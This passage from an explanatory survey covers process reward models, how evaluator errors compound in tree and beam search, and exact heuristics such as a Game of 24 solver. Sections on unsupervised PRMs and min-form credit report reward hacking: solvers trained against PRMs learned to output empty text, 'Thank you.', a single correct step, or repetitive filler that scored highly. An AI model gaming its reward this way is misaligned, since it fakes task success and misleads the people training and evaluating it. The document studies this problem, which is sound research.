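Consensus filtering doesn't need people to label steps, but it still needs the correct answers. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, May 2026), from researchers at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), describes a method that uses neither human labels nor correct answers. The method starts from the probabilities that a language model gives to a plus or minus sign after each step.

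For each possible position j of the first error, a program marks the steps before j with a plus and step j with a minus. It then adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to those signs:

S(j) = log p<sub>j</sub><sup>−</sup> + Σ<sub>t<j</sub> log p<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup>

If there is no error, every step gets a plus and the minus term disappears. Take the earlier problem about two discounted shirts, where step 2 wrongly says that 25 percent of 80 is 25. Suppose the model gives a plus probabilities of 0.9, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7 after the four steps:

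| First error | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Step 2 | 0.9 × 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Step 3 | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 | 0.11 |
| Step 4 | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.3 | 0.05 |
| None | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.7 | 0.11 |

The score S is the logarithm of the last column, so it is highest for step 2.

Used this way, the model is just an LLM judge that doesn't write out its reasoning. The new part is to score several solutions together. The program puts about 13 marked solutions into one prompt and averages their scores:

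S(j<sub>1</sub>, …, j<sub>N</sub>) = (1/N) Σ<sub>n</sub> [log p<sub>n,j<sub>n</sub></sub><sup>−</sup> + Σ<sub>t<j<sub>n</sub></sub> log p<sub>n,t</sub><sup>+</sup>]

For each solution after the first, the earlier ones serve as worked examples. A set of labels scores well if the model assigns each label a high probability given the others. Reinforcement learning trains the PRM to propose sets of labels that score well. Once trained, it scores each solution separately, like any other PRM.

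Joint scoring can give wrong labels a high score. If the solutions in the prompt are all labelled as having their first error at step 1, or all labelled as having no error, the model can easily predict the next label from the pattern. Gadetsky and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty when more than about three quarters of the labels fall into these two categories.

Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct computed the joint score and was also the starting point for the PRM. The training solutions came from PRM800K, without the human labels. Human judgment still had some indirect influence, because a PRM trained on human labels had helped to select those solutions.

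| ProcessBench F1 | GSM8K | MATH | Olympiad-Bench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as a judge | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| Unsupervised PRM | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 |

The PRM improved on its own judge by 8.5 to 13.3 points. The paper's headline gain of up to 15 points is for flawed Omni-MATH solutions, where the PRM found the first error in 34 percent, up from 19 percent. It accepted only 48 percent of Omni-MATH's flawless solutions, so a search that used it to prune would lose many good ones.

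Its average F1 was about 48, similar to the 46.5 from judge labels in the Qwen comparison and far below the 78.3 of the best supervised PRM there. The judge it improved on was also weak, since it had to answer with a single sign.

In best-of-8 selection on three sets of problems, the unsupervised PRM solved 60.1 percent, while nine supervised PRMs solved between 60.0 and 60.8 percent. These similar results don't show that the unsupervised PRM judges steps well, because best-of-8 barely separates PRMs with very different F1 scores. Two of the supervised PRMs had F1 scores of 31.5 and 73.5 but solved 60.4 and 60.6 percent.

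Gadetsky and colleagues also used the PRM to guide several separate beam searches. With a budget of 256 solutions, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model solved 6.9 percentage points more problems this way than with majority voting. Larger solvers benefited less, and this kind of search reduced their accuracy.

### Rewarding valid steps

Gadetsky and colleagues then used PRM scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a solver may learn to score highly without solving the problem. They based each solution's reward roughly on its lowest step score. For comparison, they trained a supervised PRM on the same solutions with human labels.

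The smallest solver, a mathematical Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 47.3 percent accuracy on three tests when trained with the unsupervised PRM and 43.2 percent when rewarded only for right final answers. Both mathematical solvers completed training on the unsupervised PRM's scores without learning to exploit them. With the supervised PRM, the 7-billion-parameter solver began to write empty or nearly empty responses within 50 rounds because the PRM gave them high scores.

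The unsupervised PRM failed in a different way when the solver was a general 7-billion-parameter model. After about 100 rounds, the solver began writing one correct step and then stopping. Asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote only that 2n − 7 must be 3 or −3. The PRM gave this response a score of 0.99.

That score is reasonable as a judgment of validity, because the step is correct and a solver that stops there can't make a mistake later. But rewarding only valid steps gives the solver no incentive to finish.

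Gadetsky and colleagues tested whether the labels or the training method caused the difference. They had the unsupervised PRM label the PRM800K solutions, then trained an ordinary supervised PRM on those labels. With this PRM, the solver no longer gave empty responses but instead wrote its whole solution as one long step. This suggests that the labels largely determine which weakness a solver exploits.

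### What other methods still need

Most other recent methods that avoid human step labels still depend on final answers, but some no longer need sampled completions. Jia and colleagues train a PRM directly on whether each solution has the right answer, using the weighted average of prefix scores described earlier. On Math-Shepherd solutions, this gave an average F1 of 40.2, compared with 27.8 for Monte Carlo labels. However, they still used human step labels, from the MATH part of ProcessBench, to choose one setting.

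Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, label a step by measuring how it changes the probability that a model gives to the known answer A and to several wrong answers:

score = Δ log P(A) − average of Δ log P(wrong answer)

Here Δ is the change from before the step to after it. If a step raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers that of each wrong answer from 0.2 to 0.1, the score is 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.39. If it doubles the probability of all the answers, the score is 0. When the score left out the wrong answers, the resulting PRM rated wrong steps higher than right ones more often than not.

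This took 84 percent less labeling time than Monte Carlo estimation and raised the average F1 from 27.7 to 34.6. The labels were noisy for the first steps, when the model is still far from an answer. Using Monte Carlo labels for just the first step raised F1 to 36.8 and still took 70 percent less labeling time than full Monte Carlo estimation.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) trains a model to predict, at every token, the score it will give the finished response. With only outcome labels, the model reached an average F1 of 44.9. Nikulkov points out that such a score reflects the expected result after continuation, which may differ from the quality of the text so far. A test of validity therefore probably understates how useful the score is.

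Gan and colleagues combine outcome labels with a fifth of the human labels in PRM800K. Their PRM estimates two probabilities for each step: α, that it breaks a valid solution, and β, that it repairs a flawed one. If g is the probability that the solution was valid before the step, the probability afterwards is

g × (1 − α) + (1 − g) × β

If g is 0.9 and the next step has α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the probability drops to 0.46. If the solver then corrects itself in a step with α = 0.05 and β = 0.8, the probability rises to 0.87.

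Because each probability depends on the previous ones, a label for the final outcome also influences what the PRM learns about earlier steps. Gan and colleagues tested the PRM on ProcessBench and in a beam search that kept four partial solutions and tried eight continuations of each:

| Training labels | Average F1 | Problems solved by beam search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human step labels only | 58.3 | 59.7 |
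| Outcome labels only | 56.2 | 69.5 |
| Both | 65.8 | 72.2 |

Outcome labels helped the search far more than step labels did, although they gave a slightly lower F1. The comparison somewhat favors outcome labels, because training used only a fifth of PRM800K and many more solutions with outcome labels. A language model had also removed doubtful cases from the outcome labels.

The same search solved 64.8 percent of the problems when guided by the 7-billion-parameter PRM that Zhang and colleagues had released. That PRM's ProcessBench F1 of 73.5 is higher than that of any PRM in the table, but it guided the search less well than the PRM trained on outcomes alone. It builds on an older Qwen model, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, developers who want to guide a search with a PRM should test it in that search, because a higher ProcessBench score doesn't guarantee better choices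 between partial solutions.

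## How accurate must an evaluator be before acting on it helps?

An evaluator that is right 90% of the time can be very useful for a single choice, but a search that needs it to be right ten times in a row will usually fail. The accuracy a search needs depends on how many judgments it relies on and whether it can undo a bad one. It also depends on the kind of mistake the evaluator makes, because a long search tends to find any consistent mistake.

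### How pruning errors add up

Suppose only one partial solution at each level can still lead to a right answer, and each round of pruning keeps it with probability 0.9. The probability that the search can still reach a right answer is 0.9<sup>3</sup> = 0.73 after three rounds and 0.9<sup>10</sup> = 0.35 after ten.

A wider beam leaves room for a second good branch. If the search has two good branches in every round and drops each independently 10 percent of the time, it loses both in only 1 percent of rounds. But an evaluator that misjudges one branch will often misjudge a similar one. If it drops the second branch in half the cases where it drops the first, the search loses both in 5 percent of rounds.

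Backtracking has a similar effect on the odds. If a search later returns to half of the good branches it dropped, its losses fall from 10 to 5 percent per round. If it returns to nine in ten, they fall to 1 percent.

| Chance of losing every good branch in one round (%) | Good branch left after 3 rounds (%) | Good branch left after 10 rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73 | 35 |
| 5 | 86 | 60 |
| 1 | 97 | 90 |

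Beam search never backtracks, so *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (2026) proposes an alternative that does. After each finished solution, this method deletes openings it has already explored heavily, so that it tries different plans. The evaluator must still give a bad branch a low score at some point, or the search may use its whole budget there.

These figures measure only what pruning loses. Suppose 40 percent of first steps are good, meaning they can still lead to a right answer, and an evaluator keeps 90 percent of the good steps and 30 percent of the rest. Of every 100 first steps, 54 survive, and 36 of those are good. A solver with the resources to finish 100 solutions would then finish 67 from good first steps instead of 40, but it would have to write and judge about 185 first steps. If judging takes few resources, even a mediocre evaluator is worth using once.

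### The 90 percent result

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, tried to find the accuracy at which search begins to pay. Their tasks were turning questions into database queries, using two collections called Spider and Bird, and solving GSM8K problems by writing short Python programs. CodeLlama-13B wrote the programs, and they compared three ways of using an evaluator:

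- Re-ranking is best-of-N selection among finished programs.
- Iterative correction revises a finished program for up to ten rounds.
- Tree search builds a program one line or clause at a time.

They controlled the evaluator's accuracy by using a scorer with access to the correct results and inverting some of its scores at random. At the 90 percent setting, they inverted one score in ten.

Re-ranking improved steadily as the evaluator became more accurate. Tree search did worse than re-ranking and iterative correction when the evaluator was 80 percent accurate or less, but it improved sharply at 90 percent and began to outperform them. Iterative correction usually needed a perfect evaluator to do noticeably better than the others. Chen and colleagues concluded that tree search and iterative correction need an evaluator that is at least 90 percent accurate to improve much on re-ranking.

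The tree search was probably more sensitive to the evaluator's errors because it gave an unfinished program the highest score among its completions. If all five completions of a bad step are wrong, an evaluator that is right 90 percent of the time will still give at least one of them a high score 41 percent of the time (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>). At 80 percent accuracy, this rises to 67 percent.

Even with a perfect evaluator, tree search did only modestly better than re-ranking on the database tasks. It solved 76.2 percent of the Spider questions, compared with 71.0 percent for re-ranking, and 29.3 percent of the Bird questions, compared with 27.0 percent.

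Real evaluators fell short. GPT-4-Turbo ranked a right program above a wrong one in about 76 percent of pairs on the database tasks and 94 percent on GSM8K. Running the programs and including the results in the prompt raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on these comparisons from 67 to 90 percent on Spider. But tree search with this evaluator solved 66.0 percent of the questions, while re-ranking solved 67.0 percent. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower. On Bird, one version took 296 seconds per question, while re-ranking took 17.

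The models in this experiment are now outdated, and the 90 percent figure is not a general threshold. The simulated evaluator made mistakes at random, whereas a real one often repeats the same mistakes. The simulated evaluator also scored only finished programs, because language models had struggled to judge partial ones in a preliminary trial. A search that scores unfinished work directly could need a different level of accuracy.

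### Pruning twenty crosswords

Pruning can lose solutions even when it improves the overall result. In the crossword experiment by Yao and colleagues, the search dropped a board if GPT-4 judged any remaining clue impossible to fill in, so a small error rate per clue could become a much larger one per board. If GPT-4 wrongly rejected 3 percent of clues, independently of one another, the search would drop 24 percent of the good boards that had nine clues left.

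The depth-first search ran for up to 100 steps, then output the deepest board it had reached. Yao and colleagues tested it on 20 games, then removed one part of the search at a time. They also had an oracle with access to the answers choose the best board.

| Version | Words right (%) | Games solved, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Full search | 60 | 4 |
| Without pruning | 41.5 | 1 |
| Without backtracking | 20 | 1 |
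| Full search, with an oracle choosing the board | 67.5 | 7 |

Without pruning, the search found the right solution to four games but output only one of them. The search with pruning could not solve three of these four games. Some of these failures probably occurred because GPT-4 did not recognize rare words such as "agend".

The difference between four games and one could easily be chance, but the share of right words also suggests that pruning helped on balance, presumably because it kept the search from using steps on hopeless boards. The version without backtracking scored low partly because it had only 20 steps.

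The final choice hurt the results as much as the pruning did. The full search reached the right board in seven games but output a different one in three of them.

### More search, worse answers

Later experiments have mostly tested real PRMs rather than simulated evaluators. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a PRM of the same size released by Zhang and colleagues. Over 23 sets of math problems, best-of-8 selection got 72.7 percent right, beam search 71.9 and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2. The differences were not statistically significant, and the searches generated considerably more text. At least one of the eight sampled solutions was correct for 79.8 percent of the problems, so the PRM missed an available correct solution on about 7 percent of them.

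The PRM's scores were also less informative early in a solution. Their correlation with the final result was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Some of this gap is unavoidable, although Cinquin and colleagues treat it as a flaw in the PRM. If a solver has an even chance of success from some point, a perfect evaluator would give that point 0.5 and could not predict the result.

A larger search can even do worse than plain sampling. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared how often each method found at least one correct solution. On GSM8K, PRM-guided beam search led by more than 20 points when each method produced one solution, but trailed by about 5 points when each produced 32. On the harder MATH problems, it ended nearly 30 points behind.

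They then examined searches guided by a model that estimated how promising each partial solution was. In 77 to 89 percent of the failures, the search had at some point generated a partial solution that could lead to the right answer, but had kept none of them. Choosing partial solutions partly at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, raised by up to 12 percentage points the share of rounds in which a good one survived. On the hardest problems, the best setting was close to picking at random. However, keeping a more varied set makes it easier to do well on this measure, and a solver without an answer key still has to pick one solution at the end.

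Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, tested similar ideas with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They used their PRM, which was trained on MATH problems, on MATH and four other datasets, including science questions. They also trained a second model to predict promise.

| Method | MATH (%) | Science (%) | Average of five sets (%) | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
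| One sample | 70.6 | 56.0 | 47.9 | 587 |
| Vote among 25 samples | 76.5 | 63.4 | 56.2 | 14,778 |
| Beam search on step validity | 77.4 | 44.8 | 46.0 | 19,837 |
| The same, with a final vote | 78.4 | 62.1 | 57.0 | 19,911 |
| Beam search on promise | 80.1 | 64.8 | 58.7 | 12,337 |
| Random acceptance, with a final vote | 81.1 | 70.3 | 63.1 | 15,179 |

Beam search guided by step-validity scores helped on MATH, but on the science questions it was less accurate than a single sample and generated far more text. Most of that loss seems to come from how the search picks its final answer. Voting among the five finished solutions from the same kind of search, instead of returning the highest-scoring one, raised accuracy on science questions by 17 points.

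The method in the last row never treats a score as final. It proposes a next step and accepts it with probability

(V × Q)<sup>α</sup>

where V is the estimated chance that the step is valid, Q is the estimated promise, and α sets how much the scores count. A step with V = 0.9 and Q = 0.8 has a product of 0.72. If another step has half that product, the search accepts it half as often when α is 1, and one thirty-second as often when α is 5. After five rejections in a row, it picks one of the rejected steps at random, again favoring higher scores. A good step with a bad score therefore always has some chance of surviving.

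Changing how a search uses its scores can help even if the scores stay the same. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) tested Monte Carlo tree search with Llama 2 7B trained on each task. With the standard rule, from the game-playing program AlphaZero, results stopped improving as the search budget grew. The paper replaced that rule with sequential halving, which divides each round's trials evenly among the remaining candidates, then drops the weaker half. With eight candidates and 24 trials, each candidate gets one trial, the best four get two more each, and the best two get another four each.

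| Search budget | GSM8K, standard rule (%) | GSM8K, halving (%) | Game of 24, standard rule (%) | Game of 24, halving (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.0 | 55.1 | 74.4 | 71.6 |
| Medium | 56.7 | 57.9 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
| Large | 53.6 | 58.4 | 82.9 | 85.3 |

The standard rule kept revisiting the same few branches, then chose the one it had visited most. Halving made the search explore the others adequately before choosing. The new version also added random noise to the initial ranking, but this had a smaller effect. In a separate test on GSM8K, removing the halving lowered the score by 4.7 points, and removing the noise lowered it by 1.7. The standard rule's decline on the Game of 24 is small enough to be due to chance, while its decline on GSM8K is clearer.

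All the generators in these later experiments were small, with at most 7 billion parameters. The results show that a flawed evaluator can make a larger search worse, but they leave open whether the best evaluators of late 2026 are accurate enough to avoid this.

### Can a search do without an evaluator?

A language model assigns a probability to every thought it writes, and a search can use these probabilities without paying for any judgments. Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, did this with Levin tree search, an older algorithm that always extends the partial solution with the lowest cost:

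cost(s) = g(s) / π(s)

Here g(s) is the number of thoughts so far, and π(s) is the product of their probabilities. If a partial solution has two thoughts with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, g(s) / π(s) is 2 / 0.3 ≈ 6.7. For a different first thought with probability 0.2, the ratio is 1 / 0.2 = 5, which is lower, so the search extends that one next. The search compares partial solutions from the whole tree and keeps every one it generates.

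The algorithm also guarantees a limit on how many partial solutions it extends before it finishes one. The limit is the lowest ratio of thoughts to total probability among the finished solutions in its tree. If the solution with the lowest ratio has three thoughts and a total probability of 0.05, the limit is 60. But the solution the algorithm finishes may be wrong, because the guarantee covers only reaching an end.

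Pendurkar and Sharon gave Levin tree search and depth-first search the same budget of model calls. Depth-first search needed two calls for each thought, one to write it and one to judge it. Levin tree search matched or beat depth-first search in all 14 comparisons. With Llama 3.1 8B, it answered 70.4 percent of a set of logic questions, against 49.0 percent for depth-first search, while both solved 47 percent of the sorting problems. Depth-first search often took a wrong branch early and stayed on it.

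If a program samples three thoughts that the model gave a probability of 0.01 each, and rescales those probabilities to add up to 1, each becomes 0.33. The longer version of *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) warns that this makes a branch where every sampled thought had a low probability look better than a confident choice elsewhere.

Reasoning that a model rates as probable is not necessarily correct, either. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) ran beam search on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, scoring each partial solution by how predictable its text was to the model that wrote it. The table compares single samples with a beam of four, which selected from up to 16 candidates at each step.

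| Model | Own probabilities: one sample (%) | Own probabilities: beam of 4 (%) | PRM: one sample (%) | PRM: beam of 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

The margins of error are several points, so it is more certain that there was no gain than that the losses in the third column are real. Levin tree search probably did well because it avoided the computation needed for judging and could switch branches, not because a model's probabilities are a good guide to which reasoning is right.

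### Why a long search finds the evaluator's mistakes

Dalal and colleagues explain their results with a simple model. Each candidate's score is its true quality plus random noise of size σ, and the one right candidate is better than the wrong ones by Δ. The more wrong candidates there are, the luckier the luckiest one will be. Its expected score overtakes the right candidate's when the number of candidates exceeds roughly

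n = 1 + exp(Δ<sup>2</sup> / 2σ<sup>2</sup>)

The ratio Δ/σ also determines how often the evaluator ranks the right candidate above any particular wrong one, which makes the formula easier to interpret:

| Pairs ranked correctly (%) | Δ/σ | Largest useful number of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.19 | 3 |
| 90 | 1.81 | 6 |
| 95 | 2.33 | 16 |
| 99 | 3.29 | 225 |

Small improvements in a good evaluator therefore allow a much larger search. But the limits are too strict for most problems, because the model has only one right candidate however many the solver samples. Normally a larger sample also contains more right candidates, and random noise of this kind would then never make the top-scoring candidate a worse choice than a single sample.

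Consistent mistakes are more dangerous. Suppose 30 percent of a model's solutions are right, and an evaluator recognizes all of them. It also recognizes nearly all the wrong ones, but 1 percent of all solutions contain an error that earns them the highest score of all. Best-of-N then picks a right solution only if the sample contains at least one right solution and none with that error, which has a probability of 0.99<sup>N</sup> − 0.69<sup>N</sup>:

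| N | Right solution chosen (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30 |
| 4 | 73 |
| 10 | 88 |
| 64 | 53 |
| 256 | 8 |

This evaluator misjudges only one solution in a hundred, yet with enough samples it nearly always leads to a wrong choice.

Optimizing too strongly for an imperfect evaluator's score can make the results worse, which researchers call overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this for both best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning, using a larger reward model in place of true human preferences. As optimization continued, the imperfect evaluator's score kept rising while the larger model's score eventually fell. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which such a decline is inevitable, and proposes tuning the strength of selection to stop before the decline begins. How soon it begins depends partly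 on the evaluator's training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, include the amount of that data in a formula that explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in their experiments.

A search that continues until something passes a check runs the same risk. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system for olympiad proofs that stops working on a problem once it accepts a proof. The system can try again after a false rejection but not after a false acceptance, so it requires all 16 of its judgments to approve a proof. In an audit of 300 proofs, relaxing this to 14 of 16 raised the rate of false acceptances from about 1 percent to 17 percent. If the system wrote ten wrong proofs before a right one, and its mistakes were independent, it would accept a wrong one about 10 percent of the time under the strict rule and 84 percent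 under the relaxed one.

### Reward hacking and the weakest step

In training, overoptimization can become reward hacking, where a model learns to raise its score without doing the task better. For example, some solvers trained with the unsupervised PRMs described earlier wrote one correct step and stopped.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that much of the problem comes from how training turns step scores into credit for each step. The usual method, sum-form credit assignment, gives a step the sum of its own score and all later scores, often counting distant ones less. Their alternative, min-form credit assignment, gives the lowest score to every step up to and including the worst one, and 0 to later steps.

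Suppose a solution has two steps of planning, a wrong calculation and a conclusion:

| Step | PRM score | Sum-form credit | Min-form credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| More planning | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Wrong calculation | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Conclusion | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

With sum-form credit, training makes the planning more likely and the calculation less likely, so the model can learn to plan without solving anything. Min-form credit discourages the whole path to the mistake. It also removes the advantage of adding high-scoring steps, because they cannot raise the minimum.

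When Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with sum-form credit, training collapsed after 25 updates, and the model's average score on five math tests later fell to about 30 percent, below its starting 39.5 percent. With min-form credit, the model reached 49.3 percent, about the same as the 48.3 percent it reached when rewarded for correct final answers.

But min-form credit only delayed the hacking. After about 270 updates, the model began writing empty responses or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you." The PRM scores these highly because it cannot detect that nothing more will follow.

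Adding known answers for a tenth of the training problems prevented this and raised average accuracy to 53.3 percent. Nearly all of that increase came from one small test, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0 to 82.5 percent, so the clearer benefit was stability. But when one run gave the PRM's scores double weight, the model learned to write long, repetitive solutions that still passed the answer check, and training collapsed within five updates.

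### Allowing for doubt in a score

A search can rely less on a score when it is doubtful. One warning sign is a small gap between the top candidates' scores, which a program can measure without labels. In the biology questions Dalal and colleagues examined, the top two scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44 percent of 2,770 selections. In one case, the search dropped a correct solution because it scored 0.009 lower than a wrong one.

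Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, trained a PRM to estimate its own uncertainty. For each step, it outputs the estimated promise μ and a second number, κ, which is higher when the estimate is more reliable. The training data recorded how many of 16 sampled completions had succeeded, and the PRM learned to predict a range of plausible counts instead of matching one exact fraction. The uncertainty and the adjusted score are

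σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

adjusted score = μ − λσ

where λ sets the penalty for uncertainty. Suppose step A has a promise of 0.80 but a κ of only 3, while step B has a promise of 0.70 and a κ of 83:

| Step | μ | κ | σ | Adjusted score, λ = 1 | Adjusted score, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.70 | 83 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.675 |

With the full penalty, B ranks higher. With half the penalty, A does, so a developer has to choose λ with care.

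Li and colleagues used the adjusted scores to decide when to stop sampling. Their program stops if the best solution would still win when given a pessimistic score and its rivals are given optimistic ones. Otherwise, it picks a strong rival, returns to that solution's first low-scoring step and samples new continuations from there. Compared with always writing 16 solutions, this used up to 34 percent fewer tokens and got more answers right.

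In ordinary best-of-16 selection on math problems with images, they used a related penalty that counts very uncertain steps. Average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than with a standard PRM, depending on the model they started from. These gains combine the effects of the new training method and the penalty.

The adjustment works only if the PRM is uncertain when it is wrong. If it gives a false step a μ of 0.95 and a κ of 100, the penalty with λ = 1 is only 0.02, and the search will follow that step almost as readily as it would without the penalty.

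## When does a task-specific heuristic beat a general evaluator?

A task-specific heuristic usually works better when a task has exact rules that a program can use to determine what is still possible. In the Game of 24, a short program can check in a fraction of a second whether the remaining numbers can still make 24, while GPT-4 could only guess. In larger puzzles and planning problems, a program often can't search to the end, but it may still recognize some dead ends or calculate a minimum for the remaining work. Researchers have rarely compared such heuristics with language-model evaluators in the same search. Nobody knows how to write a heuristic that judges the quality of an essay.

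### Distance and dead ends

A computed heuristic either estimates how far a state is from the goal or proves that the state is a dead end, from which no sequence of moves reaches the goal. A state's distance from the goal and whether it is a dead end depend only on the rules, so, unlike its promise, they are the same for every solver.

A distance estimate h(s) is admissible if it is never higher than d(s), the true cost of the cheapest route from state s to a goal:

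h(s) ≤ d(s)

An admissible heuristic never overestimates d(s), which is infinite only for a dead end. If the heuristic returns infinity, the state is therefore a dead end, and a search can prune it without losing any solutions.

Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, describe an admissible heuristic for a lift that carries passengers between floors. Each action moves the lift to any other floor, lets one passenger board or lets one passenger leave. The heuristic is

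h = 2W + R + F

where W is the number of passengers waiting, R is the number riding, and F is the number of other floors where somebody has to board or leave.

Suppose the lift is empty at floor 1. Ana is waiting at floor 3 to go to floor 5, and Ben is waiting at floor 5 to go to floor 3. Then h = 4 + 0 + 2 = 6. The shortest plan takes seven actions: go to 3, pick up Ana, go to 5, let Ana out, pick up Ben, go back to 3, let Ben out. The estimate is one too low because it counts floor 3 once, but the lift has to stop there twice. It can't be too high, because it counts only actions that every plan must include.

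A\*, a search algorithm from 1968, always extends the state with the lowest g + h, where g is the cost so far and h is the heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost. If the heuristic is admissible, meaning it never overestimates, A\* returns a lowest-cost plan whenever a plan exists, even if many of the estimates are too low. For example, when A\* selects a finished plan with a cost of seven, every other open route has a g + h of at least seven, so none of them can lead to a lower-cost plan.

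Admissibility does not make a heuristic useful. Pereira and colleagues point out that a heuristic that always returns zero is admissible but gives the search no guidance. The guarantee also concerns only the cost of the plan, which may not matter if any right answer will do. In the Game of 24, every solution takes exactly three equations, so the distance to a solution is already known, and a heuristic only has to judge whether the remaining numbers can still make 24.

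### Solving the Game of 24 exactly

Three remaining numbers form three pairs, and each pair has six possible results: a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients. Combining a pair leaves two numbers, which again have six possible results. A program can therefore tell whether 24 is reachable by checking at most 3 × 6 × 6 = 108 final values.

By hand, it is quicker to work backwards. Suppose combining one pair gives x and the number left over is c. The last equation can make 24 only if x is one of these six values:

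24 − c, 24 + c, c − 24, 24 / c, 24c, c / 24

The table applies this to the two states from the first section, with some values rounded.

| State | Pair combined | Possible x | c | Values of x that would make 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 10 | 4 and 4 | 0, 1, 8, 16 | 10 | −14, 0.42, 2.4, 14, 34, 240 |
| 4, 4, 10 | 4 and 10 | −6, 0.4, 2.5, **6**, 14, 40 | 4 | −20, 0.17, **6**, 20, 28, 96 |
| 10, 13, 13 | 13 and 13 | 0, 1, 26, 169 | 10 | −14, 0.42, 2.4, 14, 34, 240 |
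| 10, 13, 13 | 10 and 13 | −3, 0.77, 1.3, 3, 23, 130 | 13 | −11, 0.54, 1.85, 11, 37, 312 |

For 4, 4 and 10, the value 6 appears in both lists, so these numbers can make 24 (10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24). For 10, 13 and 13, neither row has a value that appears in both of its lists, so these numbers cannot make 24. This check covers every possible continuation, whereas GPT-4 reached the same verdict after trying two.

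A program that checks whether numbers can make 24 should use exact fractions. The numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 make 24 as 8 / (3 − 8/3), but a program that rounds 8/3 can get a result slightly below 24 and miss the solution.

This kind of test soon becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. The times below assume a program that checks a million final values per second.

| Numbers left | Final values to check | Time |
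|---|---|---|
| 3 | 108 | 0.0001 seconds |
| 4 | 3,888 | 0.004 seconds |
| 6 | 21 million | 21 seconds |
| 8 | 444 billion | 5 days |

A program can save some of this work by recognizing states that contain the same numbers. But for a long problem, checking every continuation is realistic only near the end.

### What does an exact answer cost?

A language model can write the program. *Planning with Language Models Through The Lens of Efficiency* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2024) used the open model DeepSeek-Coder to write two Python functions for the Game of 24. One lists every state reachable in one move, and the other checks whether a state is a solution. A plain breadth-first search then used these functions without calling the model again.

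They tested five versions of the first function on all 1,362 games in the list Yao and colleagues used. With each version, the search solved the 1,361 solvable games and correctly reported that the remaining one had no solution. Searching the whole list took between 3.6 and 6.9 seconds, about as long as one call to GPT-4.

Tree of Thoughts could need 60 calls for a single game, by the same researchers' count, with 15 to propose equations and 45 to judge the results. These calls would take seven minutes if run one after another at seven seconds each, and the method solved only about three quarters of the games. Later methods need less computation. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports 81 percent accuracy with 15,300 tokens, again using a language model to judge the states. The exact search is still more accurate, and it uses no tokens once the functions have been written.

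The Game of 24 is unusually well suited to a program, however. A program that can test whether 24 is still reachable from a state can also solve the game, because it finds any remaining equations during the test. The game is therefore convenient for measuring how well a language model judges states, but it gives little reason to use a language model as the judge.

The exact answer also depends on correct code. In the example conversation that Katz and colleagues published, the model's first goal test checked only the first number in the list, so it would have accepted 24 followed by an unused 1. The model corrected this after a person asked a follow-up question.

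In *Automating Thought of Search*, Cao, Katz and colleagues replaced the person who checked the model's code with unit tests. The tests checked, for instance, that the goal test accepted a list containing only 24 and rejected one containing 24 and 1, and that every move left one number fewer than before. When a test failed, a program sent the model a description of the error and a request for new code. GPT-4o needed an average of 3.4 calls to write working functions for the Game of 24, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini needed 8.8. The same functions then worked for any number of games.

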